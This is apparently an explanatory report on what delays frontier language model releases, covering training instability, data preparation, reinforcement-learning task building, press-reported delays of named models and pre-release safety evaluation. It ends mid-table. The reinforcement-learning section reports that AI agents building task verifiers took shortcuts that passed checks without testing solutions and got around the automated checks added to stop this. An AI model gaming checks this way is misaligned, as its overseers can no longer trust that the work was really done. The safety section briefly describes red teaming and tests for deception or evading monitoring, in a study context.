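A single replay may not identify the cause of a spike, because large runs do not always repeat exactly. One of the K2-Horizon replays got past the spike even from the suspect checkpoint. If several replays run without a spike, a temporary hardware fault becomes more likely. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes deliberately introducing errors into a model's calculations. Some errors caused small spikes that disappeared immediately and looked just like normal training. Others made the largest attention logit jump abruptly. This does not normally happen in healthy training, so it is a reason to check the machines before the data.

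## Why does preparing the training data take so long?

The slow part of data preparation is probably finding faults in the data, tracing them to the step that caused them and repeating the work that came after it. Many of the steps themselves run quickly on enough machines. Most bad data doesn't make the loss diverge, so engineers may notice it only after training on trillions of tokens, when the model recites advertisements, repeats itself or fails at some kinds of task.

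*Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes two small Tamil language models and reports that most of the human effort on the first went into its data. Data collection began in December 2025 and the main training run in late July 2026, although the project had no code until May. Even such rough dates are rare for very large models. *K2-Horizon* documents its data pipelines in unusual detail, but its timeline omits the gaps for data preparation, so it does not show the delay.

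### Collecting and cleaning text

For *K2-V2*, the K2 Team started with 99 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive. The team's software extracted the text, identified the language, and removed unwanted sites, low-quality documents, personal information and duplicates. This left about 6.4 billion documents containing 3.5 trillion words.

Extracting text from scanned books is harder. In one batch of 8,053 Tamil PDFs, 5,006 had only page images or no usable text, so Kumaresan and colleagues needed software that recognises letters in images. A single process would have taken weeks, but four in parallel had read 625,048 pages by mid-June. Some errors surfaced only in August, when a reviewer checked question-and-answer data for fine-tuning. In one garbled passage, 236 of 242 consonants were the same letter. A language model had given the example containing this passage a score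 of 0.97, because the answer faithfully copied the only readable words.

Removing duplicates across sources can't finish until the last source is ready. The K2 Team compared all its sources and, when it found duplicates, kept the copy from the source it ranked highest. With this method, a late addition has to be checked against everything else.

The next step is filtering for quality. The K2 Team scored 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with three classifiers and sorted each document into one of five tiers by its best score. About 28% of the tokens reached the top two tiers.

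Bad filters are easy to miss because people rarely read what a filter deletes. Kumaresan and colleagues read 41 passages rejected by one rule, which caused about half of all rejections, and found that 37 were usable. The rule had looked safe because it rarely rejected clean text, but that test is misleading when most text is clean. Suppose a collection has 990,000 clean passages and 10,000 damaged ones, and a rule rejects 1% of the clean passages and 10% of the damaged ones. It deletes 9,900 good passages and 1,000 bad ones, so 91% of its rejections are wrong. Developers who kept the original text only have to correct the filter and rerun it.

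Developers also remove benchmark questions from the training data, because a model trained on the answers gets misleadingly high scores. The K2 Team searched for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a benchmark question, extended each match and deleted documents with a close overlap. In the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched. The search misses paraphrased or translated questions. If developers discover after training that the data contained benchmark questions, they can drop that benchmark from their results, which is much cheaper than training again.

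### Ten trillion synthetic tokens

The K2 Team pretrained K2-V2 mostly on natural text. It added K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens for material that is scarce on the web, especially explicit reasoning. Other models generated 259 million programming tasks and solutions to 250 million mathematics problems. They also wrote 3.18 trillion tokens of plans, arguments and explanations based on documents the team had collected from the web.

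Finding those documents was relatively quick. One machine with eight chips could answer about 19 searches a second, so it would get through the team's 6 million questions in less than four days. Keeping the output varied was harder. An early version of the pipeline produced text that was too repetitive. The team measured this by compressing the text, because repetitive text shrinks more. They then based the writing on retrieved documents and randomly varied the instructions. For programming tasks, combining 1,304 concepts with 50.3 million combinations of settings gave about 66 billion possible prompts.

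Generating training data can also waste a lot of computing. Questions about prime numbers made up 4% of the mathematics problems but produced at least 59% of the solutions that the team discarded for running past the token limit. The team discovered this when it looked at the problems with the longest reasoning, expecting to find the hardest ones.

Another fault appeared only in a trained model. The team had collected 2.3 million coding-agent sessions, and in every one the project was in a folder called "workspace", so the model learned to look there. In tests with the project elsewhere, the model's pass rate fell by 40%. The team varied the folder names from the fourth stage of mid-training onward, so it did not have to restart training.

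The K2 Team did not check most of its synthetic pretraining text for correctness. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict checking would reduce variety. The team does remove faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops.

### A change of mix during training

Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. The K2 Team compared three mixes: one favoured web text, one mathematics, and one the instruction-style text normally used for fine-tuning. For each mix, the team trained 33 models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It used these models to predict the loss of larger models on different kinds of text, then used the predicted losses to predict scores on 13 benchmarks.

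Choosing the data mix by the small models' scores would have been a mistake, if the team's predictions are right. At 1.5 billion parameters, the mix heavy in instruction-style text averaged 40.5 and the web-heavy mix 36.6. At 31 billion, the team predicted 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mix and 57.4 for the web-heavy mix, so it chose the web-heavy one. The prediction was for a model about 20 times larger than the largest test model and a training run 340 times longer than the longest test run. But even a wrong choice would have mattered little, since the predicted gap between the best and worst mixes was only about two points.

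The team began training its largest model before all the data pipelines were final, and switched to an updated data mix after 7.05 trillion tokens. It chose the updated mix so that the two phases together would match the final mix used for most of its other models.

For example, suppose web text made up 30% of the first phase and the target was 37% of all 15.1 trillion tokens. The share needed in the remaining 8.05 trillion would be

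(15.1 × 37% − 7.05 × 30%) / 8.05 ≈ 43%

Warming up the learning rate again took 1,000 steps, or 0.2% of the run, so the switch probably used much less chip time than waiting would have. It is documented that the data was not ready when training began, but we can only infer that the switch prevented a delay, and the number of days it saved is unknown. A new mix also can't undo what the model has already learned from faulty text.

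### Tokenizing and loading

A program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens. Developers have to choose one before pretraining, because each token has its own parameters in the model. Qwen2.5's tokenizer uses an average of 9.44 tokens per Tamil word, while the one that Kumaresan and colleagues built uses 1.55. The K2 Team found that its first tokenizer handled Python code and JSON less efficiently than other open models' tokenizers did, so it gave both more weight in the tokenizer's training text. If the team had discovered a serious fault after pretraining, it might have had to train the model again.

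In post-training, software also has to mark who is speaking in each conversation. *Plumbline* (2026) describes faults in which training software formatted conversations differently from a model's official template. A check of the data caught most of these faults before any training run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that mismatches between training tools take up the most time per bug, because the symptom appears far from the cause.

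Even clean text can cause problems if the documents are in a bad order. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that, after training had started, the team noticed a loss about 0.3 lower than expected. Copies of the same document appeared one after another, so the model could presumably predict the second copy from the first. The team changed the tokenization script to shuffle large groups of documents before saving them.

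*No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, describes another fault, in software that changed the order of the data when training resumed from a checkpoint using a different number of parallel groups. The model could still learn, but engineers could not reliably replay the same batches to find out whether one had caused a loss spike.

### Faults that only a trained model reveals

The same developers trained two pilot models to find problems before their main run, stopping the first after 1 trillion tokens and the second after 3 trillion. Several data faults showed up in the pilots' output.

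| What a pilot model wrote | Fault in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What looked like a secret key, then the same settings over and over | Poorly cleaned configuration files | Better cleaning of code |
| A multiple-choice grammar question, when asked for dinner ideas | Thousands of similar questions in a public dataset | Stricter filtering |
| An endless series of similar division problems | Synthetic text from prompts with too little variety | More varied prompts |
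| Advertisements | Poor web pages that had passed the filters | More quality classifiers |

Tracing a fault in the training data was laborious because the data came from six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages and ended up in 1,053 subsets. AI agents wrote programs to search the subsets for each pattern, then inspected the stages that had produced any matches. People chose what to investigate and approved the fixes.

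The pilots used 4 trillion tokens, about a third of the main run's 11.8 trillion. After 1 trillion tokens, the main run averaged 56.8 on 22 benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for the first pilot. But the developers had also changed the training settings, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better data.

The developers resolved five larger problems in about a month. Two were the advertisements and the data order, and the other three concerned training settings. The month is documented, but it does not establish a month's delay, because some of the diagnosis took place while the models were training. The developers estimate that such work can take months without their system, but they are promoting that system. Their model also has only 30 billion parameters.

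### Is there enough good text?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If trends continued, developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on unusually many tokens for their size.

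The largest disclosed training sets are still well below the central estimate of the total stock. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public information, lists about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, including images. The supply of particular kinds of text is therefore a more immediate problem than the total stock. Kumaresan and colleagues' first Tamil collection contained 37.4 billion tokens, but only 57 million came from classical and cultural works.

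Synthetic text has eased the shortage since 2024, but developers now need computing power to generate it and time to check its variety. Their web crawls also pick up AI-written text unintentionally. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* examined English-language pages in a July 2026 crawl. Signs of AI authorship appeared in 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most pages have no date, and the share across the whole sample was about 10%, according to The Next Web (2026). Developers who wait for new crawls may therefore gain less human writing than the size of the crawls suggests.

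Developers can also repeat their best text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating the highest-quality and synthetic text several times and leaving out large pools of medium-quality text. But *Hubble* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that repeating more than 3% of the data can significantly reduce performance. Developers now deliberately repeat much more than that, so the harm probably depends on how many times each document appears as well as on the total share repeated. The K2-V2 team first removed duplicates from its whole collection so that it could choose which documents to repeat.

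The developers' accounts above describe finding substitutes for scarce text rather than postponing a release until more arrived. A shortage could still delay a model, and journalists reported a shortage at OpenAI during work on a model code-named Orion.

### Discarding most of what was collected

Later stages of training need less data, but developers can be much more selective about it. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that the company removed 95% of the fine-tuning examples for Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, and 50% for smaller ones. For the smaller Maverick, Meta used other Llama models to identify easy examples and kept the harder ones.

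At those rates, a developer that wants 100,000 examples needs 200,000 candidates for a smaller model and 2 million for Behemoth. If many of the rejected examples were too easy, collecting more like them would not help much, and a stronger model would need harder examples.

Meta may have filtered the same collection more strictly for Behemoth, and it found that light fine-tuning followed by extensive reinforcement learning worked better. The figures therefore do not show that it ran short of data. Meta also did not say that the filtering took long or delayed the model.

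### Tasks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires tasks that software can grade. A coding task needs a copy of a project, an instruction, a computer environment in which the project runs, and a verifier (a program that checks the result). Developers can't simply download trillions of these tasks.

The K2 Team built its coding tasks from past changes to public software projects. An AI agent set up each environment and wrote the verifier, which had to reject the original code and accept the known solution. Another model then attempted the task, and a judge checked the attempt for 18 kinds of failure, such as missing software or tests that never ran. About 64,000 environments passed validation. The team trained only on the 38,000 it rated as high quality, leaving out about 40% of those that had passed.

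Some verifiers met the requirement to reject the original code and accept the known solution without testing whether the solution worked. For example, a program can do this by checking only whether the solution's files exist. The agents often took such shortcuts in early runs. The team added automatic checks, but agents found ways around them, so the team also had a language model read each verifier and the record of its tests. If a bad verifier gets through, RL can reward the model for work it has not done. Developers may then have to repair the task and repeat part of the RL stage.

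Good tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. Common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, and if all of them get the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. With eight independent attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of this is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

Some reinforcement learning methods train a model by comparing its attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that all of them succeed is less than 1% when the model succeeds half the time, but 66% when it succeeds 95% of the time. Meta dropped tasks whose attempts all scored the same during Llama 4's training and repeatedly filtered the rest to keep those of medium or high difficulty. A developer therefore needs a continuing supply of harder tasks as the model improves.

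Settings can also waste good tasks. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the software ignored any attempt that reached the length limit. Most attempts legitimately needed to be longer, so the model had little left to learn from and training stalled. The fix was to raise the limit.

Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 give more detail about faults than about cost. In the K2 Team's procedure, costs arise because each environment needs an agent to build it, test runs before and after the solution, a trial attempt and a judge. The supply of data is also growing. *No Second Run* reports running agents on 220,000 software changes and collecting more than 100 billion tokens of their work.

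As in the invented example of the 90-day run, a shortage of tasks delays a release only if RL has to wait for them. The link between task shortages and delays is an inference, because neither Meta nor the K2 Team reports that a model had to wait for its tasks.

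## Which frontier models came late for reasons other than safety?

OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Google have each released a major model later than someone expected, or dropped it, without blaming safety. Technical reports explain what went wrong in training but almost never give the developer's target date. For the largest commercial models, those dates come mostly from journalists, who get them from employees, partners and investors.

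### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI began work on a successor to GPT-4 as soon as that model came out in March 2023. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project, code-named Orion, was behind schedule. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes the article at length. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024, though OpenAI had not publicly promised that date. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, but each time new problems arose and the results fell short of researchers' hopes. The Journal's account came from unnamed people close to the project.

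The Journal estimated that a six-month run cost about half a billion dollars in computing. Its sources said that Orion was at best better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. A model can therefore finish training without accident and still not be worth releasing.

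OpenAI's researchers had also concluded that the public internet did not contain enough varied, high-quality text. The company hired people to write new code and solve mathematics problems for Orion, and to explain their reasoning as they went. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day produce 5 million words, or roughly 6.7 million tokens, so a billion tokens would take them about 150 days. GPT-4 trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens, which would take them more than 5,000 years. Text written this way can therefore only be a small supplement to the training data. OpenAI also wanted to use one of its models to generate synthetic data.

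OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Fortune (2025) identified as Orion, on February 27, 2025, about eight months after Microsoft had expected it. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) called it the company's largest model yet and reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models, so a safety hold is unlikely to explain the delay. At first only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said other users would have to wait until the following week because the company lacked computing capacity. This one-week delay is the best documented in the project because Altman gave the cause at the time.

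GPT-5 followed on August 7, 2025. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg (2025) called it more of an upgrade than a leap and quoted a researcher who found it disappointing only "relative to what people were expecting."

It is unclear whether OpenAI originally intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. The Journal treated Orion, which became GPT-4.5, as the GPT-5 project, and wrote that executives would decide largely on gut feeling whether the model deserved the name. The best argument against this account is the amount of computation used in training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had historically increased training computation about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation. The GPT-4.5 team was aiming for a tenfold increase, and two of those make a hundredfold increase, so the convention would predict the name 4.5. But OpenAI then broke the convention, because GPT-5 used less training computation than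 GPT-4.5. Both accounts could also be true, since OpenAI may have planned a tenfold increase from the start and still hoped that the result would be good enough to call GPT-5.

Good test results did not guarantee a good product either. In December 2024, OpenAI published impressive results for a system that did better when it had more time and computing power to work on a problem. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati of The Information reported, citing two people involved, that most of the gains vanished when researchers turned the system into o3, a version that could chat with customers.

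### The GPT-4.5 team's own account

In a recorded conversation about the run after the release, members of the GPT-4.5 team said that the project had begun about two years earlier and that they had worked on it for about a year before training started. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes, includes many of their remarks.

If those figures are roughly right, the run began around the spring of 2024. Pretraining alone takes months, so this run could hardly have led to a release by mid-2024. Microsoft may have based its expectation on an earlier run, since the Journal counted at least two, or on a schedule that OpenAI had already given up.

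The team started training with known problems because solving them all first would have delayed the run unreasonably. No single cluster had enough chips, so the run used several at once. Hardware failures were frequent early on and became much rarer as engineers got to know the new machines. One team member recalled that the estimated time to completion on the status tracker fell from about two years to something achievable.

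One of the faults was a crash that occurred perhaps once in every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to ignore. The team had several open bugs with apparently unrelated symptoms, and its members voted on the most likely cause. The explanation with the fewest votes was right. The fault was in a simple function for adding numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library that OpenAI's code was built on. OpenAI used its own routines for most calculations but used PyTorch's in unusual cases. Its run used a part of the function that most programs never reach, and correcting one line there removed all the symptoms.

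Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking training runs, describes the same bug as a source of silent errors. Finding it took a lot of work, but the team did not say how many days. Training continued while engineers searched, so the bug may not have delayed the release. The team also did not describe a diverging loss. About half of the signs that looked very bad during the run were harmless.

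In *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) describe another problem. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which should not be in the training data. Patel and colleagues say the team realised partway through the run that employees had copied some of that code from public sources. The model had memorised those parts, so it seemed better at generalising than it was. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In the recorded conversation, the team called its internal code a very good test because it is not public.

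### Llama 4 Behemoth

Behemoth was to be the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models, with 2 trillion parameters. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Durán in *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ*, Meta had planned internally to release it in April 2025, at its first conference for AI developers. The company moved the date to June, and then to autumn or later. Meta declined to comment.

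Meta never released Behemoth and had not promised a release date. Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away* points out that in April Meta said only that the model was still training. The April and June dates therefore come only from the Journal's unnamed sources.

Those sources said that engineers were struggling to improve the model, and that some employees doubted whether it was enough of an advance to justify a release. PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted* also mentions training difficulties, which could equally mean a loss that kept spiking or a stable run that produced a mediocre model. Meta had said publicly that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

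The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* notes that while Behemoth was in training, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Meta appeared to have missed this change.

Patel and colleagues give the most detailed technical explanation, blaming the attention design, the routing of tokens to experts, the data and poorly organised experiments. They present this as their belief, and Meta has not confirmed any of it.

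Ordinary attention lets each token draw on every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. For 64,000 tokens, that means about 2 billion pairs. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, the number of pairs falls to 256 million, an eighth as many. But the first token of each block cannot draw on any earlier token in that layer. Behemoth also had some layers that covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think these were not enough. A reasoning model's working is often longer than one block, and after each boundary most layers would be unable to draw on the earlier steps. They believe Meta did not have the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem.

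The routing problem has to do with who chooses whom. In most MoE models, each token goes to the K experts that the router scores highest for it. Behemoth reportedly began with expert choice, in which each expert instead takes the N tokens that score highest for it. For T tokens and E experts,

N = K × T / E

With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and K = 1, each expert takes 8,000 tokens. This perfectly even load rules out the kind of collapse that occurred in Arcee's Trinity Large. However, several experts may pick the same token while none picks another. An expert's choice can also depend on later tokens, which do not exist yet when the model is writing an answer. For one user, the model produces one token at a time, so 16 experts would have a single token to choose from.

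Developers who use expert choice usually switch to the ordinary method before the end of training. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta made this switch partway through the run, and that the model was meaningfully worse than it would have been with the ordinary method throughout.

They also believe that Meta switched its web text during the run from public collections such as Common Crawl to pages gathered by its own crawler. The new source was better in principle, but the team had never tested its cleaning and deduplication at that scale and struggled with both. Changing data during training does not have to cause harm, since the K2 Team did so with its largest model and finished the run. If this account is right, the problem at Meta was that the new data was not ready.

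Finally, Patel and colleagues describe competing research plans with no leader to choose between them, and design features added to the model without proper separate tests. These problems would make the other three faults more likely and harder to tell apart afterwards. Nobody trained a second Behemoth with ordinary attention or cleaner data, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Meta's next moves give it some indirect support. In June 2025 the company invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work.

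Meta still used Behemoth's predictions to train Maverick and Scout, the two smaller Llama 4 models it did release.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Opus would come out in 2024. By that November, Amodei would say only that it would arrive at some point, and Anthropic never released it. The next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

Amodei gave no technical cause for the delay, but another of his remarks suggests a commercial one. According to The Decoder, he said that the small model Haiku 3.5 already matched the original Opus 3 while running faster and costing less. When small models improve that quickly, a large, expensive model has to be much better to attract customers.

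Weak results are another possibility. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said in late 2024 that their companies' next models were falling short of expectations. BGR quotes a similar Reuters report of "delays and disappointing outcomes" at major AI companies. Neither report is specific enough to explain what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus.

### DeepSeek and xAI

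Chip problems were reportedly the main reason DeepSeek delayed R2, a planned successor to its reasoning model R1. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had meant to release R2 in May. Its sources said the company had tried to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Labelling the data had also taken longer than expected. DeepSeek had not announced a release date.

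DeepSeek's next generation, V4, also seems to have come later than planned. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in January 2026 that DeepSeek expected to launch it in mid-February, but it came out around April. This is the only case here in which the developer has described serious instability, with recurring loss spikes, but no public evidence shows that the spikes delayed the release.

xAI's Grok 5 missed dates that its own chief executive had announced. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that it would be out by the end of the year, and in November he moved it to the first quarter of 2026. It missed both dates. Musk gave the first one before training had started, so a late start could account for part of the slip.

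### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Gemini 3.5 Pro is the clearest example of a missed public date. On May 19, 2026, Google wrote in *Gemini 3.5* that it was already using the model internally and expected to release it in June, but it did not release it that month.

Bloomberg then reported that Google was trying to improve the model, particularly at coding. According to Search Engine Journal's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, one source said Google had recently updated its training data to make Gemini better at coding, with disappointing results. Pretraining a large model takes months, so Google probably added this data at a later stage. Google confirmed only that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners.

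Employees also blamed how Google was organised. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* lists layers of management, overlapping coding projects in several divisions, and competition for computing resources. It also reports that Google was working with the US government on testing before release. Safety evaluation may therefore have taken some of the time, although none of the employees' complaints were about it.

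On September 30, Google said it no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was by then three months late. It announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, the same day, as The Business Times reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. Google gave no date for Argon's public release.

### Meta's Avocado and Muse Spark

Meta's new AI team also delayed a model, code-named Avocado, from mid-March 2026 to May at the earliest. The New York Times reported the delay that March, and The Indian Express reprinted the article as *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns*. On internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, Avocado beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3.0, which had come out the previous November. Meta's leaders had discussed licensing Gemini for the company's own products.

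According to the article, the delay arose during post-training. Meta finished pretraining at the end of 2025 and set the March target when it began post-training in January. The delay would have extended post-training from two and a half months to at least four. A spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the delay, but repeated an earlier message that the model would be good and that more would follow.

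Meta released a model called Muse Spark in April 2026. If this was Avocado under its public name, it came out about a month after the original target but earlier than the Times had expected. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) found that it trailed DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks. Meta had held Behemoth back over doubts about its quality, but it released Muse Spark even though the model did not lead the field.

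Outside developers who wanted to use Muse Spark in their own software had to wait longer than the public. As of June 3, Meta still had no firm date for giving them access, nearly two months after its head of AI had said it was coming soon, according to TechNews' *Meta 三度延期 Muse Spark 發表時程，開發者耐心快磨光了* (2026).

### The causes compared

| Model | First date, and who gave it | What happened | Main cause reported |
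|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Mid-2024, unnamed sources | Came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 | Weak results, too little data |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025, unnamed sources | Never released | Weak results |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | 2024, Anthropic | Never released | Not established |
| DeepSeek R2 | May 2025, unnamed sources | Had not appeared when V4 came out | Problems with Huawei chips |
| DeepSeek-V4 | February 2026, press reports | Came out around April 2026 | Not established |
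| Grok 5 | End of 2025, Musk | Missed that date and the next one | Not established |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026, Google | Cancelled in September 2026 | Weak coding |
| Avocado | March 2026, unnamed sources | Put back to May at the earliest | Weak results |

In four of the eight cases, the main reported cause was that the model was not good enough. None of the three companies involved (OpenAI, Meta and Google) confirmed this. Poor data, a design mistake or a hidden bug can all produce a disappointing model, so this explanation often leaves the original fault unknown.

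Data is the underlying cause cited most often. Sources mentioned it for Orion, R2 and Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Patel and colleagues suspect it for Behemoth. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, linked the company's weakness in coding to its lack of a popular tool for programmers, which would have supplied it with data. Meta responded to its problems by assigning about 3,000 engineers to write RL tasks full time. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, expects one good task a week from each engineer. At that rate, Meta's engineers would need about 13 weeks to match the 38,000 coding tasks that the K2 Team built with AI agents, though Meta's tasks might be much harder.

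R2 was the only one of these models whose delay was attributed mainly to chips. A shortage of computing power also held up GPT-4.5 for a week and was one of several complaints at Google. None of these delays was attributed to a lack of electricity, although power failures interrupted Reflection's Beam run.

No source attributes any of the eight delays to a diverging loss, perhaps because instability usually causes shorter delays. Even the many rollbacks in the largest K2-Horizon model would add about a month at most to a 90-day run, whereas Orion was about eight months late and Gemini 3.5 Pro was three months late when Google cancelled it. Engineers can undo a spike by going back to a checkpoint, but if a finished model is weak, they may have to repeat post-training or train a new one. Instability may still have contributed to some of these delays, especially Behemoth's, because none of the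 companies except DeepSeek has described it in any detail.

Developers often replaced a late model instead of finishing it. Behemoth, Claude 3.5 Opus and Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out, and DeepSeek moved on to V4 without releasing R2. Of these developers, only Google is known to have announced the cancellation. A new name lets a company that has missed a date set a new schedule, but the replacement may also be a different model. Google's Argon is larger than its earlier Pro models, so it is not simply Gemini 3.5 Pro renamed.

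### Why the sample is biased

These cases cannot show how often large models are late, because journalists rarely report that a model arrived on time. Suppose developers release 50 large models and 10 are late. If journalists write about the schedules of eight late models and two punctual ones, 80% of the models they cover will be late, compared with 20% of all models.

The sample also over-represents companies that announce dates early. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro a month ahead and publicly missed the date. It announced the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day of its release, so outsiders would not know if that model was weeks behind an internal schedule.

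The reported causes are probably biased as well. Many employees can see that a model scores worse than its competitors, but far fewer watch the loss curve or know why a run was restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Frustrated employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist, and ten current and former employees described their frustration for Bloomberg's article on Google. This would make weak results and bad management seem more common than they are, and technical faults less common. Technical reports, which rarely cover abandoned models, have almost the opposite bias.

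Companies' own explanations are selective too. OpenAI said publicly that it was postponing its open-weight model for more safety testing, a reason that makes a developer look responsible. Admitting that a model is worse than a competitor's doesn't help a company's image, so that explanation usually comes from anonymous sources.

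## How much time does safety evaluation add before release?

Safety evaluation takes from a few days to several months, but developers rarely disclose how much of that time delayed the release of a finished model. In the two best-documented cases, extra testing delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by up to about a week and OpenAI's open-weight model by about three weeks.

### From a trained model to a release decision

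Most leading developers follow a safety framework, published rules on which dangerous abilities to test for and what safeguards each level of ability requires. Bloomberg Businessweek describes the one Anthropic used in early 2025. A model at AI Safety Level 2 might explain how to make a biological weapon, but no more usefully than a search engine would. A Level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. If a model reached Level 3, Anthropic would have to strengthen its safeguards, and until they were ready it would have to weaken the model, block some answers or delay the release.

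Tests for dangerous abilities often start with standard sets of questions, which engineers can rerun on each new checkpoint. A common one in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test. Even expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own fields, according to Epoch AI.

The slower part is elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. A low score may mean the model lacks an ability, or only that it refused to answer, ran out of time or had the wrong tools. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, lists remedies including more computing time, better tools, better instructions and further fine-tuning. Testers may also need a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Someone then has to check the results for refusals and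 software bugs that lowered the score.

Scores also depend on how testers count successes. Anthropic reported some of its weapons tests as pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested abilities at maximum reasoning effort and everyday safety at the lowest settings, which account for most use, so the two kinds of test need separate runs.

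Anthropic has also run a trial with people, because questions alone can't show whether a model would help a real person. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no such trial at the six other developers it examined.

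Small groups give imprecise answers. Suppose each group has nine people, and plans are scored out of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the difference between the groups' averages is

20 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 9.4 points

A difference of 15 points could easily be due to chance. Halving the sampling error would take four times as many people, and the developer would have to recruit them and have their plans graded.

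In adversarial testing, or red teaming, experts try to make the model do something harmful. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers and gave them successive snapshots of the model starting in early March 2024. The first three phases used an internal tool, but the last used the full iPhone app and couldn't begin until a working version was ready. Testing continued until late June, about six weeks after the launch on May 13.

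Alignment tests check for behaviour such as deception, sabotage or attempts to evade monitoring, which a model may show only rarely. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Software can carry out many runs at once, but people still have to examine the suspicious ones.

Outside evaluators then apply their own methods. Before they start, they and the developer have to agree on confidentiality, secure access and which versions of the model they will see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators given one to three weeks often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs.

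Building safeguards can take several rounds, because engineers have to fix the weaknesses that testers find and then test again. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need Level 3 safeguards, but that the company began preparing them because it expected a later model to need them. The safeguards were in place when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If Anthropic had waited for that model's test results before starting, building the safeguards could have delayed the release.

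Finally, the company's leaders decide whether to release the model, and its staff publish the results, usually in a system card. A late change to the model can force staff to restart some of the work.

| Step | What can start on earlier checkpoints | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
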